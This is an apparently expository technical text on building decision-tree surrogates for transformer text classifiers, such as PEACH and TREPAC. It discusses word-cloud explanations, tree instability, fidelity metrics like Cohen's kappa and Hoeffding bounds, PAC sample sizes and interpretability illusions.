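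Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a similar method with a richer model of the inputs. They describe the training data as a mixture of $K$ clusters. Cluster $j$ has a weight $\phi_j$ and, for each feature $i$, a bell curve with mean $\mu_{ji}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. The tests on the path to a node confine each feature to a range from $s_i$ to $t_i$. The algorithm first recalculates each cluster's weight according to how much of the cluster lies inside all these ranges:

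$$\tilde\phi_j \propto \phi_j \prod_i \left[F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)\right]$$

$F_{ji}(x)$ is the probability that feature $i$ is at most $x$ under cluster $j$'s bell curve, so each bracket is the probability that the feature falls within its range. To generate each point, the algorithm picks a cluster using the new weights and draws every feature from the part of its bell curve inside the range. The original model then labels the point. The algorithm chooses the split that most reduces Gini impurity over these points.

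Every point drawn this way reaches the node. An older method, born-again trees, draws points from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node, so few are left at the deeper levels. In all twelve comparisons, Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than ordinary CART trees fitted to the same models' predictions, though the gains were often small. For a forest trained on 569 breast cancer cases, fidelity measured by the F1 score (maximum 1) rose from 0.945 with CART to 0.957 with their method. With only 97 prostate cancer cases, it rose from 0.818 to 0.900.

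They also proved that as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one the greedy procedure would produce with unlimited data. This doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because the greedy tree of a given size may match the model poorly.

Artificial examples can also reduce fidelity. Craven tested TREPAN without them on six problems. Fidelity fell on three and barely changed on two, one of which already had thousands of real examples. On the sixth, a telephone dataset, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Many features in that dataset depend on one another, but TREPAN sampled them separately, so it fitted the tree to the network's labels for combinations that do not occur in reality.

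Embeddings are likely to cause the same trouble. Their coordinates are correlated, and real documents occupy only a small part of the 768-dimensional space. An artificial embedding is easy to generate and the classification head can label it, but there may be no text that the transformer would map to it. The tree could use its few splits on regions where no document falls. An artificial embedding also has no words, so it can't contribute to a node's word cloud.

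Generating text avoids those problems, but deleting words from existing reviews, as LIME does, produces sentences that few people would write. A language model could write more natural ones, but a prompt can't specify that a review's feature 12 must exceed 0.3. The only option is to generate many reviews and keep those that reach the node, as born-again trees do, which is wasteful.

Most text classifiers allow a simpler solution. Craven notes that unlabelled real examples can serve as the queries where they are plentiful. A website with millions of reviews can run its classifier on 32,000 of them, which gives an average of 1,000 for each of the 32 nodes at depth five of a full tree. Nodes that fewer reviews reach would need a larger sample, but real reviews preserve the dependencies between features, and the sample includes mistakes that the classifier makes on new text.

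### Single trees and forests in PEACH

Cao and colleagues compared ID3, C4.5 and CART on their nine datasets, each as a single tree and as a forest. A forest combines the votes of several trees, each grown from a random selection of the features. The table gives percent accuracy on gold labels, with the size of the best single tree.

| Dataset | ID3 | C4.5 | CART | Best forest | Leaves, best single tree | Depth, best single tree |
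|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP | 79.7 | 79.6 | 78.4 | 81.9 | 341 | 29 |
| SST2 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 38 | 11 |
| MR | 86.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 176 | 18 |
| IMDB | 87.4 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 702 | 95 |
| SICK | 84.8 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 244 | 18 |
| BBCNews | 96.9 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 7 | 5 |
| TREC | 95.8 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 92 | 12 |
| 20ng | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 119 | 10 |
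| Ohsumed | 56.1 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 65.1 | 616 | 80 |

The choice among the three algorithms changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but it may have affected tree shape more. C4.5 produced the best single tree on only two datasets, IMDB and Ohsumed, and those trees are by far the deepest in the table. The IMDB tree reached the 95-level maximum. Paths that long usually mean that the tree is splitting off a few documents at a time, which C4.5's gain ratio encourages. IMDB is also the largest dataset and Ohsumed has the most labels, so the splitting criterion may not be the only cause of the depth.

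Where forests did better, they typically led by one to three points, but by 8.5 on Ohsumed. Individual trees make different mistakes, and voting cancels some of them. Cao and colleagues still show readers a single tree because they found the forests too crowded, with too many rules. A reader of the Ohsumed forest would have to follow an abstract through ten trees and count the votes.

The decision is sensible, but the tree shown is usually not the model that achieved the main reported score. On Ohsumed, the fine-tuned BERT classifier scored 65.8% and the forest came within a point of it, while the best single tree was more than nine points behind. Most of the single trees are also too big to read. The exception is BBCNews, where the seven-leaf tree fits on a page and was more accurate than any of the forests.

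### How much the tree changes with the sample

A fitted tree can change a great deal when the documents change a little. In the example with 20 reviews, ID3 preferred feature 7 by 0.278 to 0.236. Replace one positive review that lies above the threshold on feature 7 with another positive review that lies below it, and leave the counts for feature 31 as they were. The gain for feature 7 falls to 0.191, so ID3 now puts feature 31 at the root. Each branch then receives different documents, and every split further down may change too. (CART would keep feature 7, but only just, with an impurity drop of 0.126 against 0.125.)

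Renard and colleagues warn that correlated features make this worse. A reader who sees only the one the tree happened to use may think the others are unimportant. The fidelity of their trees also varied with the data. In tests on 134 economic indicators, TREPAN trees with one condition per split averaged 74% fidelity, with a standard deviation of seven points over five divisions of the data.

Bastani and colleagues measured structural instability by extracting ten trees with each method from one model of diabetes risk and counting how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. With 2,000 samples per split, born-again trees matched at 22% of positions and trees from the new method at 52%. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 25% and 67%. More data helped when it reached the nodes where it was needed, but a third of the positions still differed between trees extracted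 from the same model.

Trees that differ this much can have similar fidelity, so high fidelity doesn't show that a tree's splits reflect how the classifier works. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared twelve ways of summarising random forests. In their classification simulations, picking the forest's most typical tree was the best way to reproduce which variables the forest used, but several other methods matched the forest's predictions better.

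Cao and colleagues do not report how much a PEACH tree changes with a new sample of documents. Anyone building one can check by growing several trees from random subsets and comparing them. The comparison should cover how the trees divide the documents as well as which features they split on, because two trees may split on different features at the root and still send nearly the same reviews each way. Their word clouds would then look alike, and the difference would matter little to the reader. If the trees divide the reviews differently, the explanation given by the top splits depends on the sample.

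## What the nodes show a reader and what they leave unexplained

A reader cannot tell from a split on an averaged feature which film reviews go left and which go right. Other work on embeddings has the same problem. *AI for Regulatory Affairs* (2025), which compares classifiers for medical devices, notes that explanations of its forests show embedding vectors, which may not correspond to the contributions of individual words. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) fits short formulas to embeddings and leaves connecting influential coordinates to the input text for future work.

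Splitting on words would make the tests readable, but a single word is often a poor test. Cao and colleagues give the example of "party", which could belong to politics, sport, business or entertainment. *ACT* (2025) grew three-level trees on word scores and found that the chosen words were often generic, such as "our" and "any". Its own method uses a plain-language question as the test at each node and has a language model answer it. PEACH keeps the numerical test and attaches a picture to it.

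### From a threshold to a word cloud

To draw a node, PEACH collects every document whose path passes through it. It converts the text to lower case, breaks it into words and removes stopwords, which are common function words such as "the" and "of". It then ranks the remaining words by TF-IDF and draws the top 100 as a word cloud. TF-IDF rewards words that occur often but in few documents. In its usual form, the score of a word $w$ is

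$$\text{tf-idf}(w) = \text{tf}(w) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where $\text{tf}(w)$ counts the occurrences of the word, $N$ is the number of documents and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number that contain it. Suppose "said" occurs 600 times at a node and appears in 900 of 1,000 news articles, while "growth" occurs 80 times and appears in 100 of them. With natural logarithms, "said" scores 63 and "growth" scores 184, so "growth" ranks higher.

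Cao and colleagues don't state whether $N$ covers the whole dataset or only the documents at the node. If it covers only the node, a word that appears in every document there scores 0, even if it appears in no other documents and is the best clue to the node's contents.

Two optional filters reduce the number of words in the cloud. One keeps only a single part of speech, such as adjectives for film reviews. The other keeps only named entities, such as organisations and places in news articles. Both rely on automatic taggers, whose mistakes let some unwanted words through.

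The filters change only how the tree is drawn, but they can mislead the reader. If the drawing shows only adjectives, any sentiment tree will look as if the classifier relied on adjectives, even if it relied on the names of actors.

### Reading the published trees

In the tree that Cao and colleagues drew for BBC News, the first split keeps technology and business articles together, and a later split separates them. The researchers suggest the two topics overlap because many articles are about technology companies.

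That is plausible, but the split is weak evidence for it. With five equally common topics, Gini impurity at the root is 0.8. A split that sends two whole topics one way and three the other lowers it to 0.6, and so does a split that isolates a single topic. CART, which grew the most accurate BBC tree, scores these clean splits equally, so a few stray articles can determine which topics stay together. The classifier's own probabilities would be a better check. If business is usually the second most likely label for a technology article, that would support the suggested explanation.

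The word clouds in the film-review tree include "documentary", "funny", "romantic", "cast" and "Hollywood". Positive and negative words tend to appear on paths to leaves of the same sentiment.

To explain one prediction, PEACH draws the document's path through the tree and highlights the words the document shares with the word clouds on that path. Exact matches are green and synonyms are yellow. PEACH finds synonyms with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. In a business article, many business terms match exactly. An entertainment article about music has both exact matches and looser ones, such as "musician" with "music", but the named-entity filter leaves hardly any words for this article. For a politics article, the matches are names and positions of people in government, and the filter brings out countries and departments.

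Film reviews in the MR dataset have fewer words to match against the word clouds, averaging 19 words compared with 388 for BBC articles. One positive review calls its subject "playful" and "appropriate", and the word clouds on its path through the tree contain "good", "fun", "engaging" and "enjoyable". A reader can easily accept these words as the reason for the label, and most judges in the PEACH evaluation preferred such displays to LIME and anchors.

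But a long business article will share words with a 100-word cloud drawn from other business articles, whatever feature the tree used to group them, so matches are easy to find. Preprocessing can also remove the words that mattered. Standard stopword lists include "not", so "Not bad at all." would contribute only "bad" to the cloud of a positive leaf.

### Two tests, one cloud

Trees that split on different features can show identical clouds, because a cloud depends only on which documents reach the node. A new review may still pass one tree's test, such as "feature 12 exceeds 0.3", and fail the other's, such as "feature 40 is below −0.1", so a reader can't tell from the cloud which branch the review will take.

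The same problem affects whole classifiers. Suppose one sentiment classifier responds to words of praise and another to a punctuation quirk that happens to accompany praise in the dataset. If they label the reviews alike, their positive leaves can contain the same reviews and have the same clouds. When a classifier is highly accurate, the combined cloud for its positive leaves will look much like one drawn from the reviews with positive gold labels, which can be made without a classifier.

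Coherent clouds can also come from features that have no single meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences with the highest values on individual coordinates of BERT's CLS vector. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages reported dated events, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each collection suggested a clear but different meaning for the coordinate.

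This was typical. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions in the embedding space, and 14% of randomly drawn sets. Across the four collections, a coordinate showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The result for random directions is the most worrying for PEACH because it suggests that even an arbitrary combination of coordinates could produce a sensible-looking word cloud. However, Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT without fine-tuning and examined only extreme values, whereas a PEACH node includes every document on one side of a threshold. A node's description may also remain accurate enough while new documents resemble the old ones, and it is most likely to mislead when the classifier is applied to a different kind of text.

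Cao and colleagues also use word clouds to compare embeddings. For a positive film review, the tree built on RoBERTa has clouds with words like "moving" and "engaging". The tree built on ELMo, an older language model, is muddled and has "amusing" on the negative side. They take this as a sign that ELMo didn't capture the pattern, but the tree may have failed to recover what the classifier had learned. The fine-tuned ELMo classifier labelled 75.1% of MR reviews correctly, while the PEACH model built on it labelled 51.0% correctly, about as good as guessing.

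Their medical case study has a similar weakness. They fine-tuned BERT and BiomedBERT, a version pre-trained on medical literature, to classify chest X-ray reports as disease or normal. On 250 test reports, the BERT tree reached 95.6% accuracy and the BiomedBERT tree 97.6%, a difference of five reports. For two reports of disease, the BiomedBERT tree gave the right label and showed a fairly clear path, while the BERT tree gave the wrong label and its word matches were spread over both classes. Cao and colleagues conclude that such pictures could help medical experts choose a model, but the accuracy figures already favour BiomedBERT. And because the BERT tree got both examples wrong, they don't show whether its matches are equally scattered when it is right.

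### The encoder stays unexplained

Even a perfectly readable test would explain only the last step of the classification, because the tree stands in for the small classification head, the simplest part of the classifier. By the time the tree receives its features, the encoder (all the transformer layers that turn the text into an embedding) has already dealt with negation, tone and context.

The tree's levels also don't correspond to stages in the classifier. Cao and colleagues describe PEACH as simulating the decision-making process, but the classifier's head computes the scores for all labels at once. Only the tree first narrows an article's topic to business or technology and then separates the two.

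Word matching can't supply the missing explanation, because the encoder's response to a text may not depend on the words in the cloud. Gao and colleagues named internal signals after vocabulary words and found that most of the predictive signals were active in texts that didn't contain the word they were named after.

An image encoder's similarity scores can be far from a person's judgement. ProtoTree, an image method that Cao and colleagues cite as a forerunner, compares parts of a picture with stored examples at each node. *This looks like what?* (2025) reproduces a case in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to bird images that may look quite different to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, misled a related method with specially designed noise and with ordinary JPEG compression artefacts. A text encoder may likewise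 place two reviews close together for reasons that their shared vocabulary doesn't reveal.

### What a summary of groups can still expose

The word clouds can still help an auditor decide where to look for faults, even if they don't identify the cause, because they describe how the classifier's embeddings group documents. If the cloud for a sport leaf is full of software terms, something is wrong with the classifier, the tree or the labels, and reading a few of the documents should show which. Cao and colleagues present PEACH for this use, as a way to find model mistakes and debug datasets.

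A related method has found faults of this kind. In *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022) drew word clouds for a BERT sentiment classifier and found "book" prominent among the words that pushed film reviews towards negative. The dataset contained many negative reviews of films based on books, and the classifier had learned the association. Their word clouds for a toxic-comment classifier featured "woman", "black", "gay" and the surnames of politicians.

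Unlike PEACH's, those clouds size each word by how much its removal affected the classifier, and a second version of each cloud subtracts the word's average influence on the other labels. "Film" scored 0.60 for positive reviews and 0.25 for negative ones, which leaves 0.35 for positive and nothing for negative. PEACH could use a similar subtraction by drawing the words that are more common on one side of a split than on the other. Its clouds would still describe documents, but they would show how the documents on the two sides differ.

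A group can also be too mixed to summarise. *PRIME* (2023) criticises methods that look for an image classifier's failures by clustering embeddings, because images in one cluster may have different attributes and no single caption fits them all. A node's word cloud could have the same problem, with the most frequent theme hiding a smaller group of documents that the classifier handles badly.

### Editing the words and watching the classifier

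A cloud can raise the suspicion that a classifier relies on "book". An intervention can test it, by changing the word and running the classifier again. Ventura and colleagues do this by deleting a set of words and comparing the label's probability before the deletion, $p_o$, with its probability afterwards, $p_f$:

$$x = (p_o - p_f)\left(\frac{p_o}{p_f} + \frac{p_f}{p_o}\right), \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

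The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value of 0.5 or more is treated as highly influential. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives 0.15, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.99.

In one of their examples, BERT labelled a long review negative with 99% probability, although the gold label was positive. Deleting both occurrences of "there" changed the prediction to positive. A PEACH cloud would probably not contain "there", because it is on standard stopword lists.

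A reader can delete the most prominent cloud words from the documents at a node and run the transformer again. The new embeddings show whether the documents still pass the node's test, and the head's output shows whether their labels change. If the documents still pass, the test probably did not depend on those words. *DISCO* (2024) looks for shortcuts in the form of rules that link a word sequence, such as "the best movie", to a label, and rules like these would give the reader specific phrases to try deleting.

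It is also possible to edit the feature itself. Adding $\delta$ to every coordinate in a feature group $G$ raises the group's average by $\delta$. With two labels and a linear head, the difference between the label scores changes by

$$\Delta(s_1 - s_2) = \delta \sum_{i \in G} (w_{1i} - w_{2i})$$

If the weight differences cancel out, the classifier's output doesn't change, but the tree may send the document down another branch and give it a different label. A tree can split on such a feature because the feature is correlated with others that the head does use.

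Research on features inside language models has adopted a similar double check. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests whether a description fits both the texts that activate a feature and the effect that amplifying the feature has on the output. PEACH's clouds address only the first part of this check. *FADE* (2025) cites earlier findings that the two kinds of measure often correlate but do not necessarily imply a causal relationship.

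Heavy deletion is a poor test because it leaves unnatural text. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting one word lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by 3.5 points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4. A fair test therefore changes few words and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number at random, as Gao and colleagues did. Replacing words keeps the text more natural, but good replacements are hard to automate. Ventura and colleagues successfully swapped adjectives for their opposites, but the same procedure turned the verb "was" into "differ".

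A deletion can also have no effect because the text repeats itself. BERT labelled "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." negative. Deleting one sentence left the prediction unchanged, but deleting both "awful" and "bad" reversed it. Someone who tried only the sentence deletion might wrongly conclude that "awful" didn't matter.

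## Measuring how well the tree matches the classifier

Deleting words from a few reviews tests one branch of a tree at a time. To check whether the whole tree is a fair summary of the classifier, a developer can count how often the two give the same label. This requires documents that were not used to fine-tune the classifier or grow the tree.

### Fidelity and its refinements

For $n$ held-out documents $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let $C(x_i)$ be the classifier's label and $T(x_i)$ the tree's. The measured fidelity is

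$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[T(x_i) = C(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Gold labels do not appear in the formula, so any unlabelled documents of the right kind will do.

A single percentage can flatter a tree when one label is common. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 comments and labels 900 acceptable and 100 toxic:

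| | Tree: acceptable | Tree: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: acceptable | 890 | 10 |
| Classifier: toxic | 60 | 40 |

The fidelity is 93%. But a "tree" with no splits, which labels every comment acceptable, would score 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement $F_0$ that two unrelated labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\hat F - F_0}{1 - F_0}, \qquad F_0 = \sum_k q_k r_k$$

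Here $q_k$ and $r_k$ are the shares of documents to which the classifier and the tree give label $k$. In the example, $F_0 = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$, so the 93% tree has a kappa of $0.07/0.14 = 0.5$. The tree with no splits has a kappa of 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that imitate neural networks for tabular data, accepts a rule as a faithful surrogate only if its average kappa is at least 0.8, so the 93% tree would not meet that standard.

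The tree's per-class fidelity is 98.9% on comments the classifier labels acceptable but only 40% on those it labels toxic. A moderator who wants to know why the classifier removes comments would therefore learn little from this tree.

The same calculation works for each leaf. *ReasonX* defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the classifier gives the leaf's label to a document that reaches it. Overall fidelity is the average of the leaf fidelities, weighted by the share of documents that reach each leaf. Printing each leaf's fidelity on the tree diagram would partly answer the objection that readers can't tell where a surrogate stops being faithful.

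Matching labels ignores how sure the classifier was. A review with a positive probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99. R Documentation gives a measure for probabilities, with one value per label:

$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left[p_k(x) - t_k(x)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left[p_k(x)\right]}$$

$p_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $k$, and $t_k(x)$ is the tree's, usually the average of the classifier's probabilities over the training documents in the leaf. A tree that gives every document the same probability scores 0. A constant offset doesn't change the variance, so a tree whose probabilities were all 0.1 too low would still score 1. The average difference therefore needs a separate check.

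A high R-squared may mostly reflect agreement on the label. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions, using the log-odds of the answer, $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by correct answer. R-squared is prone to the same inflation for a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, whose probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Computing it separately for each predicted label would show the inflation.

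Neural networks can also be harder to match on log-odds than other models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models after querying them. The mean R-squared for log-odds was 0.976, and a neural network had the lowest average of any model, at 0.923. The researchers had expected the tree-based models to be the hardest.

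### Equal accuracy does not mean equal labels

Cao and colleagues report accuracy for PEACH and never fidelity. The one limits the other, but often only loosely.

Suppose the classifier has accuracy $a$ and the tree has accuracy $b$ on the same documents. If $a + b$ exceeds 1, both must be right, and so agree, on at least $a + b - 1$ of the documents. Whenever one is right and the other wrong they disagree, and that happens on at least $|a - b|$ of them. So

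$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \;\le\; \hat F \;\le\; 1 - |a-b|$$

On the MR film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was 0.867 and that of PEACH with a depth limit of three was 0.869. These accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from 0.736 to 0.998, or between about seven and more than 900 disagreements on the 3,554 test reviews. If the two models' errors were independent, fidelity would be $0.867 \times 0.869 + 0.133 \times 0.131 = 0.771$. The actual fidelity is probably much higher, because the tree uses RoBERTa's own embeddings and should misclassify many of the same reviews, but the accuracies alone can't establish that.

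The main PEACH results leave the same uncertainty in nearly every case. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy of the fine-tuned classifier, then that of PEACH built on its embeddings. The last column gives the bounds for BERT.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | XLNet | ELMo | Possible fidelity to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP | 81.9 / 81.6 | 82.4 / 81.9 | 66.5 / 65.0 | 81.9 / 80.9 | 69.0 / 63.8 | 63.5–99.7 |
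| SST2 | 90.9 / 88.5 | 93.2 / 93.8 | 90.7 / 88.5 | 90.7 / 90.3 | 80.6 / 63.2 | 79.4–97.6 |
| MR | 85.7 / 85.3 | 86.7 / 87.2 | 82.1 / 80.4 | 87.9 / 79.0 | 75.1 / 51.0 | 71.0–99.6 |
| IMDB | 87.0 / 87.1 | 89.2 / 89.3 | 87.9 / 87.8 | 90.5 / 89.9 | 80.4 / 72.5 | 74.1–99.9 |
| SICK | 85.3 / 83.7 | 88.1 / 87.7 | 83.8 / 83.4 | 72.7 / 83.2 | 60.8 / 56.5 | 69.0–98.4 |
| BBCNews | 96.9 / 97.5 | 95.9 / 94.7 | 91.7 / 92.1 | 95.9 / 96.4 | 84.5 / 90.0 | 94.4–99.4 |
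| TREC | 87.0 / 97.8 | 97.2 / 96.8 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 95.0 / 96.6 | 79.0 / 70.2 | 84.8–89.2 |
| 20ng | 85.5 / 84.9 | 80.2 / 80.0 | 79.4 / 78.3 | 79.9 / 77.6 | 53.7 / 16.4 | 70.4–99.4 |
| Ohsumed | 65.8 / 64.9 | 65.5 / 65.1 | 51.8 / 49.7 | 66.9 / 63.8 | 35.9 / 28.4 | 30.7–99.1 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that PEACH matches or outperforms the fine-tuned models, and they list preserving the models' prediction behaviour among their contributions. The accuracies support the first claim well for RoBERTa, where the tree and the model are never more than 1.2 points apart, but poorly for ELMo. Testing the second claim requires fidelity figures. The tree's and BERT's accuracies are high enough to guarantee a fidelity above 90% only for BBCNews. The guaranteed minimum is between 63.5% and 84.8% for seven of the other datasets, and under a third for Ohsumed.

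PEACH's largest accuracy gain in the table limits how faithfully it can explain BERT. On TREC, PEACH was 10.8 points more accurate than BERT, so it must have given a different label on at least 54 of the 500 questions, and its fidelity to BERT cannot exceed 89.2%.

If fidelity is 95%, the tree's accuracy is within five points of the classifier's, but five points may be the transformer's whole advantage over a simple word-counting model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the same problem with networks that predict numbers instead of labels. Linear surrogates could have a high R-squared with a network and yet miss its gains over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

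### How far to trust a measured fidelity

A fidelity of 93% on 1,000 comments is an estimate of the tree's fidelity $F$ over all the comments the classifier will receive. If the test documents are an independent random sample of these, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error:

$$P\left(|\hat F - F| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$\delta$ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true value. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $t$ is 0.043, so the true fidelity lies between 88.7% and 97.3% with 95% confidence. Halving the interval takes four times as many documents. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so its interval is wider than that of the usual normal approximation, which is about ±0.016 here.

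Per-class figures are less certain because they use fewer documents. The tree's 40% match on toxic comments comes from only 100 of them, which gives an interval of ±0.136. Choosing among trees also widens the interval. If a developer grows 20 trees and keeps the one with the highest fidelity on the same 1,000 documents, an interval that covers all 20 must use $\delta/20$ in place of $\delta$, which raises $t$ to 0.058. A cleaner approach is to choose the tree on one set of documents and measure its fidelity on another.

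Some developers only need to know that fidelity is high enough. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025), which extracts small state machines from black-box models, turns the inequality into a pass-or-fail test. The user sets a target agreement $p$, a slack $\gamma$ and a risk $\varepsilon$, then draws

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

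inputs and accepts the surrogate if it disagrees with the model on at most $n(1-p)$ of them. For a target of 95%, with slack and risk both 0.05, the test takes 600 documents and allows 30 disagreements. A tree that passes has a fidelity of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

A stronger guarantee would cover every possible input, not just a random one. This is feasible when the source model is a forest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree equivalent to a given forest, though the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Sampling is the realistic choice for a transformer.

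### TREPAC: a guarantee from the training sample

A held-out test requires documents that were not used to grow the tree. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee from the sample used to grow the tree. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the tree's fidelity is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

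The TREPAC algorithm draws $m$ inputs, labels them with the classifier and chooses splits by entropy. The user sets the maximum number of splits, $n$, and the number of disagreements with the classifier to tolerate, $k$. TREPAC queues a new node for further splitting only if it contains more than $k/(n+1)$ disagreements. A tree with $n$ splits has $n+1$ leaves, so if every leaf has at most $k/(n+1)$ disagreements, the tree has at most $k$ in total. Growth stops when the queue is empty, the tree reaches $n$ splits, or its total disagreements fall to $k$.

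The theorem gives the sample size. If $|H|$ is the number of trees the algorithm could produce, then

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k, \qquad m \ge \frac{k}{\varepsilon}$$

For trees with three splits on 22 yes-or-no features, Ozaki and colleagues take $|H|$ to be $3^{22}$, about 31 billion. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and no disagreements allowed, the formula gives

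$$m \ge \frac{\ln(3^{22} \times 0.2/0.1)}{0.2} = \frac{24.17 + 0.69}{0.2} \approx 124$$

A short calculation shows why 124 random samples are enough. A bad tree, one with fidelity below 80%, matches the classifier on any one sample with probability below 0.8, and on all 124 with probability below $0.8^{124}$, or about one in a trillion. Even with 31 billion bad trees, the chance that any of them matches on all 124 is at most 3%, well below the permitted 10%.

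The version of the formula that Ozaki and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 gives 132 for the same case. The revised version has an extra factor of $\varepsilon$ inside the logarithm, which comes from a step in the proof that doesn't hold when $k$ is 0, but the direct calculation shows that 124 suffices anyway. The formula's count of trees is also rough. It gives 31 billion trees with three splits, but there are at most 851,840, since these trees come in five shapes, with 22 choices of feature at each split and two labels at each of the four leaves. For 18 splits, the largest size they tried, the same expression gives too few trees.

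One test of TREPAC used the pronoun predictions of four language models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Each sentence had a blank in place of its subject, followed by a birth period, a place and an occupation, as in "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make 360 sentences. The model filled the blank, and the tree used the 22 features to predict whether the model would fill it with "she" or "he".

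With so few sentences, Ozaki and colleagues could also check the trees against all 360. These are the averages over ten runs for trees with up to ten splits, grown on 409 samples with ten disagreements allowed:

| Model | Fidelity on the sample | Fidelity on all 360 sentences | Sentences with a different pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 98.0% | 94.4% | 20.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7% | 97.3% | 9.8 |
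| BERT-base | 97.8% | 96.0% | 14.5 |
| BERT-large | 99.8% | 99.1% | 3.2 |

All four fidelity scores are far above the guaranteed 80%. Fidelity was lower on the full set than on the sample, as expected, because a sample drawn with repetition misses some sentences. But the sample is larger than the full set, so running each model on all 360 sentences would have taken fewer queries and measured fidelity on the set exactly, with no need for a guarantee. The experiment is more useful as a check on the theorem than as an example of when it is needed.

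Occupation mattered most in the trees. The most common rule, which made up half of those extracted, linked "nurse" to "she". The next most common rules linked "industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" to "he". A reader can understand these splits without a word cloud because the features are facts stated in the sentence.

The theorem assumes that some tree in the allowed class matches the classifier exactly. A size limit can make this false, since a classifier may need 50 splits when the user allows three. The calculation with bad trees doesn't depend on this assumption, so the guarantee still holds for a small tree with at most $k$ disagreements, but there may be no such tree. In the pronoun experiments, trees needed 18 splits to match all four models on every sampled sentence, and at least ten to stay within five disagreements. A three-split tree with more than $k$ disagreements has no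 guarantee, however large the sample.

The theorem needs a finite number of trees, but embedding features are continuous, so a threshold on one can take infinitely many values. A developer could get around this by fixing 100 thresholds in advance for each of 70 features. A tree with seven splits and two labels then has at most $7{,}000^7 \times 2^8$ versions for each shape. For a full tree of depth three, the standard bound $\ln(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ gives a sample size of 1,411 documents to guarantee 95% fidelity with 95% confidence, provided the tree makes no mistakes on them. Finding enough documents would be easy for most websites, but finding a seven-split tree that agrees with a transformer on all of them would be much harder. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses sample sizes of this kind to estimate the correctness of every tree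 in a size-limited class, which suits a search for the best compromise between size and fidelity. A held-out test is a simpler way to certify one finished tree, and it doesn't require an exact match.

### When the documents change

All these guarantees apply only to documents like those in the sample. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that fidelity can fall on other inputs. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal vectors by keeping only a few directions or by replacing each vector with the nearest cluster centre. A simplified model that kept four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with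 it.

The same gap appeared in models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for repeated names. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one component, agreement on these names fell to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

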